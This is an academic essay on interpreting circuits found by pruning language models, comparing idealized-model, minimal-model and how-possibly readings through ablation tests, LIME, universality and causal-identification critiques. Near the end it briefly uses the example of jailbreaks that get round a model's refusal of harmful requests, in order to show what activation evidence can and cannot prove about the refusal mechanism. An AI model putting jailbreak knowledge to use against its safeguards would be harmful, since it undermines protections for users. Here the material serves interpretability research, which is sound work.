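To run the circuit, the researcher has to replace each missing signal with a number. If she offers the running circuit as a model of the full network, those numbers become part of her description of it. The table lists what common steps imply about the full network if we take them literally.

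| Step | What it implies about the full network | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a head off the diagram | Nothing about that head | Omission |
| Study only one kind of sentence | Nothing about other sentences | Omission |
| Keep the MLPs running without explaining them | They do whatever they normally do | Omission |
| Set a signal to zero | The component outputs nothing | Distortion |
| Set a signal to its average | The component ignores differences between inputs | Distortion |
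| Copy a signal from another input | The component responds to text that isn't there | Distortion |
| Cut a single edge | One receiver gets a different signal from the others | Distortion |
| Rescale a kept part | The part has a strength it doesn't have | Distortion |

Strevens says that scientists "framework" part of a causal story when they presuppose that it works and explain only the rest. Wang and colleagues did this with the MLPs in GPT-2 small, which they left unexplained. Their explanation depends on the MLPs but contains no false claims about them.

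Freezing a node at its average can be a severe distortion, even though it looks mild. In Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, the sign of one node marks the type of string. Over equal amounts of both types, that node would average about zero, which normally means that there is no string. Gao and colleagues kept this node, but a researcher who froze a similar one at its average would give later components the value for "no string" even inside a string.

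Cutting single edges distorts the network in a different way. In a transformer, all components that read the residual stream at the same point receive the same total. When a researcher cuts the edge from one head to another, the receiving head gets a total without the first head's true signal, while the other components reading at that point get a total that includes it. This mismatch cannot occur in the intact network on any input.

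Because the circuit is not retrained, everything it implies about the kept weights is true unless a researcher rescales something. Its false implications concern the signals that reach those weights.

### Strevens's test on one frozen head

Ablation differs from Strevens's test, though the two are easy to confuse. Strevens's test removes a statement from an explanation. If we remove "this head contributes 2", we know only that the head contributes one of the values it can take. Ablation replaces that statement with an equally specific one, such as "this head contributes 0".

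Suppose a model picks "Mary" when a score is positive and "John" when it is negative, and each name is correct half the time. A circuit contributes +1 when "Mary" is correct and −1 when "John" is. A head outside the circuit contributes +2 and −2 in the same cases, so the full model's score is +3 or −3 and its answer is always correct. The head's average contribution is 0, and fixing its contribution at that average leaves a score of +1 or −1. The circuit still gets every answer right, so the head appears to contribute nothing.

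Strevens's test can be applied to the head in a sentence where "Mary" is correct. If we know only that the head contributes either 2 or −2, the score is either 3 or −1. The right answer no longer follows, so the head is a difference-maker and freezing it is not harmless. If the head contributed only 0.5 or −0.5, the score would be 1.5 or 0.5. The model would pick "Mary" either way, so freezing the head would be harmless.

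We can state the condition generally. Let $V_j$ be the set of values that component $j$ takes on the stated inputs, let $c$ be the constant at which the researcher freezes it, and let $B$ be the behavior to explain, such as which name the model picks. Freezing $j$ is harmless exactly when

$$B\big(N(x;\ y_j \leftarrow v)\big) = B\big(N(x)\big)$$

for every stated input $x$ and every value $v$ in $V_j$, as well as for $v = c$. An ordinary ablation test checks only $v = c$.

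Whether the condition holds depends on the behavior being explained. The head that contributes 0.5 doesn't change which name the model picks, but it does affect the size of the score, so a researcher who wants to explain that size can't freeze the head.

When many components are frozen, the condition has to hold for every combination of their values, not only when one changes at a time. Suppose the circuit contributes 1 to the score and two discarded heads normally add 0.6 each. The model still picks the right name if one head takes the opposite value, since the score is then 1, but if both do, the score falls to −0.2 and the model picks the wrong name.

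Causal scrubbing requires nearly the same of supposedly irrelevant nodes. A circuit that has passed only the easier test with averages hasn't passed Strevens's. The circuit in the first example also fails Potochnik's more lenient standard if the purpose is to explain why the model picks "Mary", because the frozen head supplies two-thirds of the score. This is like a case in which genetic drift outweighs natural selection.

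Some philosophers doubt that we can judge a model's idealizations one at a time. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common way to show that an idealization is harmless, which is to correct it and see that the model's predictions barely change. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects to the underlying assumption that a model splits into accurate parts that are responsible for its success and inaccurate parts that distort only what is irrelevant. His objection has some force for transformers. Their normalization steps rescale the residual stream according to its overall size, so freezing one signal slightly alters how later components receive all the others.

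However, researchers who study networks can correct idealizations far more easily than most scientists. Nobody can observe an infinite population of bats and then make it finite, but a researcher can switch any attention head back on and rerun the model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set too high a standard for checking idealizations, and that physicists justify them by several procedures that stop short of full reversal. For a circuit, restoring the frozen parts in groups would be a partial check of this kind. Researchers have begun to measure how much the omitted parts matter.

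### The same defense for other explanations of AI

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealization to defend methods much cruder than circuit analysis. His main example is LIME, which explains a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, records the AI system's decision on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The features with the largest terms in the formula are supposed to be the ones that mattered most to the decision.

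Critics call this rationalization. The formula works quite differently from the system and sometimes gives a different output, so they think it probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still provides understanding. He also cites a game-theory model of vampire bats, which share blood from their hunts with hungry neighbors. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but still helps explain how sharing could evolve.

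Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mistake. An idealization simplifies the model, marks irrelevant factors by giving them obviously false values, and focuses attention on a particular causal pattern. He concedes that anyone can invent a simple, false model, so these signs count only when the model also meets ordinary scientific standards, such as predictive power.

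A circuit has an advantage over LIME's formula because its weights come from the network it explains. But flagging irrelevant parts with a false value works less well in pruning. Physicists who set molecular forces to zero have independent reasons to think the forces hardly matter. In pruning, the researcher usually discovers which parts seem irrelevant by freezing them, so the frozen value adds no further evidence that they are. An average is also less obviously false than zero, so a reader may not notice that it is false.

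Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at minimalist idealization, without testing whether it succeeds. Some idealizations fail. In 2021, a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the limit.

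Her proposed check starts with the purpose of the explanation and the type of idealization that would serve it. It then asks for a rule that the explanation must pass, and for evidence that users understand its limits. She considers several rules based on Strevens's test. One, called map, requires the explanation and the AI system to give the same output for every input. Another, called elimination, concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If $b$ is the system, $X$ is the full set of features and $I$ is the supposedly irrelevant ones, then

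$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I.$$

Removing any selection of the irrelevant features should leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan suggests that a successful minimalist idealization may need to satisfy both rules. She concludes that LIME and a related method, SHAP, fall short. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original system only about 85% of the time, and she knew of no experiment that tested elimination.

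Both rules carry over to circuits. The map rule is a strict form of behavioral faithfulness. The elimination rule applies if we replace input features with network components. Its requirement to test every selection then becomes important, because running a pruned circuit tests only one, the removal of all the discarded parts at once. If one discarded head adds 2 to the score and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would change the score. The 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit allow about 3 × 10³⁵ selections, so researchers could test only a sample.

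Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends explaining a complex model with a simple surrogate, which he values for what it helps people do with the original model. A surrogate is a separately built model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the complex one. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a model that predicts diabetes risk, and people could use the tree to identify high-risk groups. Páez argues that surrogates are not idealizations in either of the usual senses. They are not Galilean idealizations, because a surrogate with all the detail restored would be the model it was meant to explain. They are not minimalist idealizations either, because many different surrogates can be equally accurate, whereas he thinks there is only one correct set of difference-makers.

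Páez's first argument applies to circuits too, since restoring everything that was pruned gives back the full network. The second is less convincing. Even if several explanations match the outputs equally well, there may be one correct set of difference-makers, which comparing outputs cannot identify. Páez says that surrogates have no known ground truth to be checked against, but a circuit's parts are also parts of the network, so researchers can intervene on them in the network and find out whether they make a difference.

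The wider dispute is still open. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists the lack of guaranteed fidelity among the main criticisms of methods like LIME. Knoks and Raleigh returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025), published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

### Explaining the network and explaining the world

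A network can itself be an idealized model of something. Sullivan therefore treats how an explanation idealizes the network and how the network idealizes the world as separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show why it is easy to confuse explaining a network with explaining the phenomenon it predicts. A scientist trains a network that predicts a phenomenon reliably, obtains a faithful explanation of the network, and concludes that she has learned how the phenomenon works. But reliability compares the network's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the network. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not justify her conclusion.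 Oh and Jin explicitly include circuits among these explanations. They think such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, but only with outside support, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

An idealization that makes a circuit more accurate about the world can be a bad idealization of the network. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit uses averaging, for example, whereas Python keeps an exact record of which brackets are open. A circuit that counted brackets correctly would be closer to how Python works, but it would describe the network less accurately.

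### Whether "idealization" can excuse any error

The most obvious objection to the idealized-model view is that it makes circuits impossible to refute. If a circuit leaves out a head that matters, its defenders can say they idealized the head away. If it predicts the wrong output, they can say no idealized model is perfectly accurate.

Automated pruning makes it harder to treat the subnetwork as an idealized model. Weisberg defines idealization as intentional distortion. A physicist who neglects the forces between molecules knows what she is neglecting and roughly when it will matter. But when Bhaskar and colleagues pruned CodeLlama-13B, gradient descent determined which of its millions of edges to cut. The researchers intended to distort the model in general, but nobody considered each distortion and judged it harmless.

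The best reply is that researchers who idealize have to say which falsehoods they are using and why those falsehoods do no harm. Sullivan warns against declaring an explanation successful by announcing a new type of idealization that permits its errors, and she requires researchers to justify whatever type they choose. *Put it to the Test* (2025) similarly argues that the outputs of explanation methods should be testable if they are to provide scientific understanding.

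A researcher who presents a circuit as an idealized model has to state the behavior, the inputs, and the value that replaces each missing signal. She also has to either claim that the frozen parts make no difference and test this by varying them, or admit that they do make a difference and explain why they are incidental to her purpose. She should state that purpose before she sees the results, so that she can't choose whichever purpose the circuit happens to serve.

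By this standard, Gao and colleagues' manual adjustments to the bracket circuit are easier to defend as idealizations than as descriptions of the mechanism. They disclosed the changes and checked how much similar changes hurt performance on general text. The indirect-object circuit plausibly explains why GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability on ordinary sentences of the kind Wang and colleagues studied, although they would need to vary the frozen heads to establish this. It is much less plausible as an explanation of how the model responds to damage, because it failed the hardest completeness test.

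## The view that the subnetwork is a minimal model of a whole class of systems

The mechanistic and idealized-model views both treat a circuit as an account of the network it came from. But other language models besides GPT-2 small also complete the sentence with "Mary", and a researcher may care less about GPT-2 small's particular heads than about why separately trained models of different sizes can all do the task. A circuit could help to explain this shared ability, and so serve as a minimal model, even if it describes no single network accurately.

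In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some models explain because an argument separate from the model shows why most of the details don't matter. Most philosophers think instead that a model explains because it accurately represents the relevant features of its target. Batterman and Rice call theories of this kind "common features" accounts, and they include those of the mechanists, Woodward, and Strevens, who focuses on difference-makers.

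### A fluid made of particles on a grid

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of flowing liquid. Its particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each moves one step at a time in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momenta cancel, the particles turn 60 degrees. Water doesn't work like this, but with thousands of particles and some smoothing, the model flows much as real fluids do. In a pipe, for example, it reproduces the curve for how the flow slows from the middle toward the walls.

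Batterman and Rice think the model is too crude for its accuracy to explain why it works. They ask three questions instead:

1. Why are the features that the model shares with real fluids necessary for this behavior?
2. Why are all the other details irrelevant?
3. Why do such different fluids have those features in common?

They look for the answers in renormalization, a procedure physicists use to remove detail from a system step by step. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates it with a grid of particles that each point up or down. A physicist groups the particles into blocks of four, replaces each block with a single particle pointing the way most of the four did, and shrinks the grid to restore the original spacing. Under the right conditions, the grid keeps its large-scale behavior despite losing three-quarters of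 its particles. After enough rounds, the system reaches a fixed point, where the procedure no longer changes anything. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines the term more loosely, as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences.

The lattice gas and ordinary fluids belong to one such class. In both, particles affect only their neighbors, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. The shape of the molecules and the forces between them can otherwise vary without changing the pattern of flow.

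The second example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with a genetic tendency to have sons get more grandchildren than average. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies if females are scarce. At equilibrium, the population as a whole spends equal resources on each sex:

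$$n_m c_m = n_f c_f,$$

where $n$ is the number of offspring of a sex and $c$ is the average cost of raising one. If sons and daughters cost the same, their numbers are equal, and if a son costs twice as much, there are half as many sons. The model applies to both sheep and mule deer and leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes them.

### Whether shared features explain after all

Marc Lange's *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015) raises three objections to the account. First, if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to one class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, but scientists don't reason that way. Second, membership in the class is itself a feature the model and water share, so the account may reduce to a common-features account. Third, an explanation can cite a symmetry without explaining why the symmetry exists, so Lange sees no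 need to explain why the features are so widespread.

*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of Batterman and Rice, replies that the first and third objections mistake what Batterman and Rice are trying to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, not how one particular fluid behaves. The explanation is the argument that places the systems in one class, and neither the lattice gas nor the water explains the other. The paper grants, in response to the charge of collapse, that class membership may be a common feature, but denies that it shows how accurate a model must be.

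This answers the objection about asymmetry, but it limits the account's use for circuits. If a minimal model does not by itself explain any particular fluid, then a circuit treated as a minimal model does not by itself explain any particular network.

Povich adds that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. Similarly, knowing that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, doesn't tell us why it is. To find out why some liquid crystals fall outside the lattice gas's class, physicists have to study the crystals, whose rod-shaped particles give them a preferred direction. Povich concludes that the lattice gas explains fluid flow because it correctly represents the features the flow depends on, and that renormalization is a way to discover them. This seems more plausible than the original account,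 since a lattice gas that lost momentum at every collision would be little use for explaining water. Povich's view still requires someone to establish which features matter across the class.

Roberto Fumagalli argues in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) that minimal models cannot teach us about real systems unless we add information or assumptions about those systems. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) extends the criticism with cases from economics and biology, such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated. Fumagalli uses the term "minimal model" only for models that have no similarity to any real target, and he says his critique does not directly apply to Batterman and Rice, who use the term less strictly. It does not directly apply to a pruned subnetwork either, because the subnetwork shares its weights with a real network. But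 the subnetwork shares no weights with separately trained networks, so a researcher needs further information to draw conclusions about them.

### A minimal circuit is not yet a minimal model

The word "minimal" has two senses here that are easily confused. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion and Gao and colleagues' search for the smallest circuit both concern how much a researcher can remove from one network. A minimal model in Batterman and Rice's sense must belong to the same class as the systems it models, which cannot be shown by counting nodes or edges. It need not be small or be a part of any of those systems.

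Pruning resembles renormalization in that both remove detail while preserving a behavior. A minimal circuit is a kind of fixed point, because pruning it again by the same test removes nothing more. But physicists put water and the lattice gas in one class because these two very different systems arrive at the same fixed point, whereas a researcher who prunes one network has only one starting point. The mask may show which parts that network can lose, but it contains no information about other networks.

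A researcher who treats the circuit as a minimal model has to say which class of systems it models. The class could be networks of different designs, repeated training runs of one design, or even subnetworks of a single network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that differing circuits within a single network share a core. The researcher then has to name the behavior that the members of the class share and show that the differences between them don't affect it.

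Such an argument might be built on the bracket-counting circuit. Gao and colleagues traced their sparse model's errors on long lists to its use of an average, and dense models share the weakness. A standard attention head gives earlier tokens weights that add up to one, so it computes an average regardless of which channel carries the signal or how large the network is. Researchers have not yet shown that the dense models also track depth with an average. If they did, the circuit would help to explain a weakness of the whole class.

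### Evidence that separately trained networks are alike

Universality is the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks develop similar internal representations despite different random starting weights, widths and architectures. Researchers can explain this similarity in some simplified networks. In networks with a very large number of random features, for example, the law of large numbers makes the overall result nearly the same whichever features are drawn. This answers Batterman and Rice's second question for those networks, because it explains why the starting weights don't matter. For more realistic networks, the paper more tentatively attributes the similarity to structure in the data.

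Similar representations don't guarantee similar circuits, however. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same data could learn entirely different circuits for modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) later found that the networks' representations share the same geometry. Whether these networks form one class may therefore depend on how much detail a researcher uses to describe what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against generalizing from one training run. Researchers who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease shouldn't treat it as an account of the disease until they have found it consistently in retrained copies.

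### Testing for a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, come closest to providing the missing argument. They try to determine whether two networks carry out a task by the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. In their terms, an interpretation is a description of an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations are all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. An interpretation thus defines a class of networks that differ in detail, much as a fixed point defines a universality class.

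Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They start with a network and alter or ablate components that earlier tests found unimportant for the task, which gives them variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then measure how well a linear formula can convert one variant's internal activations into another's. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be no closer to other variants of A than to variants of B. With $p_A$ for the share of trials in which a variant of A is at least as close to its own kind, and $p_B$ for the same share for B, the score, which they call congruity, is

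$$1 - \left|p_A + p_B - 1\right|.$$

If both shares are one half, the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own kind, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. But the score can also be 1 when the shares are unequal. If A's variants are nearly identical and B's are scattered widely around them, $p_A$ could be 1 and $p_B$ could be 0. A high score is therefore better evidence when researchers report the two shares separately.

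Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected broad similarities between different algorithms.

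Sun and Toneva then turned to the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and a different one that recurs across the Pythia models, a family of language models of many sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between them. They conclude that researchers can interpret Pythia-2.8B on this task by studying Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

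This is evidence that size makes little difference to how Pythia models do the task, and pruning a single model could not have provided that evidence. It is also a reason not to treat all models that pick "Mary" as one class, since the two families apparently do the task differently. GPT-2 small's circuit would be a poor minimal model for Pythia even though both produce the same name.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. Congruity for articles and prepositions was no different from the average.

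Their mathematical results put limits on what similar activations can show. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between two interpretations, measured by how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other, and let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between the two networks' representations. Under assumptions about how representations relate to circuits,

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + e.$$

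Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, and $e$ covers approximation errors and differences in output. A vague interpretation such as "finds the name that occurs once" has very different implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and the bound guarantees little even if the representations match perfectly. Conversely, a second result implies that the interpretations must differ if the representations differ by more than the errors allow. Both results depend on the similarity measure, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that one common measure can be low for two networks that store the same features.

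Sun and Toneva's method also assumes part of what a minimal-model explanation has to prove. They make the variants using earlier tests of which components are unimportant, so they take irrelevance inside each network for granted and test only whether the networks resemble each other. A high score shows that a difference is irrelevant without explaining why, and Povich made the same objection to renormalization. Sun and Toneva say that equivalence alone doesn't identify the shared interpretation, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks.

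### What a class can tell us about one network

A circuit counts as a minimal model when researchers have found the same pattern in a range of networks, identified the features it depends on, and shown why the remaining differences between the networks don't matter. For the indirect-object circuit, researchers have partly shown that the pattern recurs across networks, but they have done little to show why the differences don't matter. Theorists can explain this for some simplified networks, but those are very different from the language models that researchers prune.

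Even a complete explanation of this kind would be of limited use to someone deciding about one deployed network. She would first have to examine the network for evidence that it belongs to the class, and from its membership she could then infer only the behavior that the class shares. The lattice gas helps explain why water and many other liquids flow alike through a pipe, but an engineer can't use it to find out whether the liquid in her pipe is poisonous. Similarly, a deployed model could pick "Mary" by the same steps as every other model in its class and also respond unusually to one rare name. An explanation of the class would leave out that response as an irrelevant detail.

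## The view that the subnetwork shows only how the network could do it

The three views so far all go beyond what a pruning experiment can show by itself. The experiment shows that one part of the network produces the behavior when the researcher switches off the rest. A skeptic can accept this result and still doubt that the intact network works the same way. To the skeptic, the indirect-object circuit is a how-possibly explanation. It describes one way GPT-2 small could pick "Mary", but the model may actually use another.

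How serious this criticism is depends on what a how-possibly explanation achieves, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the 1950s.

### The melted teaspoon

Pearson (2018, *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*) traces the idea to William Dray, who proposed it in 1957 against Carl Hempel's theory of explanation. Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular facts, which shows that it had to happen or was at least probable. Dray answered that people sometimes ask for an explanation because an event seemed impossible, and then a good answer only has to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened". He considered such an answer complete because it responds to a different question from Hempel's.

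Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), replied with the example of a teaspoon that melts in a cup of hot punch. This puzzles anyone who thinks metals melt only at much higher temperatures. Telling him that some alloys melt in hot punch may be enough to satisfy him, but a full explanation also has to establish that this spoon was made of such an alloy. Hempel largely agreed with John Passmore, who had written that an answer to a how-possibly question is either a guess or the sketch of a full explanation.

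Pruning can answer Dray's kind of question. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit shows that a tiny fraction of CodeLlama-13B's edges can solve Boolean-logic problems nearly as well as the full model, even though someone might assume that it needs most of them. For Hempel, this would be like learning that the alloy exists, when someone still has to check whether the spoon is made of it.

### Unfinished explanations or a kind of their own

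Many philosophers of biology agree with Hempel that how-possibly explanations are unfinished. Pearson describes Robert Brandon's 1990 account, in which a complete explanation of a trait as an adaptation needs evidence of five things: that natural selection acted on the trait, why the environment favored it, that the trait is inherited, how the population was structured, and which version of the trait came first. A biologist with only some of this evidence has shown how the trait could have evolved, in a way that fits the evidence so far. David Resnik added that such explanations can also lack some of the causes and are useful mainly as guides to further research.

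Patrick Forber argued in 2010 that some how-possibly explanations are complete. He distinguished local explanations, which concern a particular population, from global ones, which use a formal model of an abstract population. A global explanation is complete once it shows that an outcome is consistent with a stated set of assumptions. A pruned subnetwork resembles a local explanation because it concerns one real network, and a global one because the researcher shows that a behavior follows from conditions she has set.

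Pearson thinks that a how-possibly explanation can also be complete when the question is whether a general type of explanation suits a subject. For example, Wilhelm His, a 19th-century biologist who built crude physical models of developing animals, could show that a physical approach to development was promising even if his models were wrong in detail. The indirect-object circuit arguably had similar value. It made it credible that researchers could explain a language model's behavior with a few dozen labeled parts, and this would still be credible if some of the labels turned out to be wrong.

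*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* also gives several kinds of how-possibly explanation a place in science. But *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A mask with unlabeled parts shows only that something is possible, while Wang and colleagues' division of heads into seven classes is at least an attempt to explain how.

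Bokulich (2014) argues in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* that philosophers have paid too little attention to how abstractly scientists frame what they want to explain. Her example is tiger bush, vegetation that grows in regular bands, which scientists reproduce with highly idealized simulations. A simpler example from Hempel shows why the framing matters. If someone heats a copper rod while pulling on it, either the heat or the pull is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but explaining how much longer it got requires both. Similarly, a circuit can explain which name a network picks without explaining the margin by which the network prefers it.

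Craver places models on a scale from how-possibly to how-actually. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained guess about a mechanism, and its parts may not exist. For example, someone could simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-plausibly model is between the two ends of the scale and fits what scientists know about the parts, what they do and how they are organized. Craver has a separate scale for completeness, from a sketch with gaps to a full description, and he warns that words such as "encode", "inhibit" and "represent" can hide the gaps.

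A pruned subnetwork has an unusual place on the first scale. Unlike a LISP simulation, it is made of parts that certainly exist in the network, and those parts have done the task under test conditions. But the researcher still lacks evidence that they do it in the intact network.

### A real ability that explains nothing

Philippe Verreault-Julien's account fits this situation best. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018), he proposes that the two kinds of explanation differ in what they claim, and that models supply evidence for one claim or the other. If $p$ is the thing to explain and $q$ is what explains it, the claims are

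$$p \text{ because } q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond\,(p \text{ because } q),$$

where the diamond means "it is possible that". Either claim can be true or false.

In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, Verreault-Julien (2023) shows that $p$ and $q$ can both be facts even though $p$ did not happen because of $q$. He uses Schelling's checkerboard model, in which each agent moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own type. The board ends up segregated, although this mild preference is not a preference for segregation. Verreault-Julien accepts that mild preferences really do tend to produce segregation, but he doubts that they are why many real cities are segregated. Many people say in surveys that they want their own group to be in the majority, and housing discrimination could separate groups by itself, so the cities would probably still be segregated without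 the mild preferences.

He compares this to a fragile mug, wrapped in protective packaging, that someone smashes with enormous force. The mug breaks, but its fragility is not the reason.

For a circuit, $p$ is the fact that the network picks "Mary", and $q$ is the fact that it contains parts able to pick "Mary" when the rest of the network is frozen. A successful pruning experiment establishes both but doesn't show whether the network picks "Mary" because of those parts.

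### From "contains" to "uses"

We can set out the inference that researchers make from a circuit $C$ as an argument:

1. With its weights unchanged and everything outside it held at stated values, $C$ does the task on the stated inputs.
2. So the network contains parts that can do the task under that ablation.
3. When nobody ablates anything, those parts exercise this ability, and the network's output results from their doing so.
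4. So the network uses $C$ to do the task.

The pruning experiment establishes the first statement, which implies the second. Inferring the fourth also requires the third, which researchers often leave unstated and can't establish by comparing the two networks' outputs.

The third statement can be false even when the circuit performs perfectly. Suppose another network picks "Mary" or "John" by the sign of a score. Its main route contributes +3 when "Mary" is correct and −3 when "John" is. A spare route would contribute +1 or −1 in the same cases, but another component cancels that contribution whenever the main route is active, so the intact network's score is always +3 or −3. A mask that deletes the main route and the canceling component leaves a score of +1 or −1, so the spare route gets every answer right. The spare route has the same weights as in the original network, but it contributes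 nothing to the intact network's answers.

The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small are somewhat like this spare route. A mask that kept them and dropped the ordinary name-movers might still yield the right name, but it would misdescribe what the model normally does.

Verreault-Julien tests for an actual explanation by asking whether $p$ would still be true without $q$. In the example, a researcher can delete the spare route from the intact network, see that the score doesn't change, and reject the circuit. But if she deletes the main route, the spare one takes over and the answers stay correct. Judging by the answers alone, she would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its main route. To see that it does, she has to look at the score, which falls from 3 to 1.

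Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that produce the song. A network can similarly fail at a task after an ablation because the ablation disrupted later components, rather than because the ablated part was doing the task.

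### The same complaint in causal terms

Researchers in causal inference call a causal claim identified when the evidence and stated assumptions together rule out the rival answers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, complain that interpretability researchers rarely state their assumptions. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric captures the behavior of interest. The second assumption fails in the example with the spare route.

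Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six partly discussed these assumptions, and four stated none. Eight fully or partly treated a measure of success, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions. The other two were critiques of methods.

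Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again neither coder found a dedicated section. This second result is weak evidence because the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but one person coded them, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't use the audit to estimate how common the problem is.

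Lin and Liu are also too hard on Wang and colleagues, who they say never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues' analysis of backup heads and their completeness test both address it. They did not discuss this work in terms of identification, but they tested one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list.

Lin and Liu propose a publication rule that would require authors to say whether a claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They acknowledge that the resulting sections of papers could become boilerplate. Even so, requiring authors to write out the third statement of the argument above would at least show readers what to check.

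Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what evidence each kind of claim needs. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher rung. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal.

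| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations occur together with refusal | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
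| Changing the activations on one particular prompt would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery on the middle rung. Ablating a circuit shows the average effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts. It does not show that the circuit is the only one that would work, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts. To generalize, a researcher needs an assumption about what stays the same between the tested prompts and the new ones, and enough variety in the tested prompts. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, no experiment on those prompts can separate a component's response to sentiment from its response to topic.

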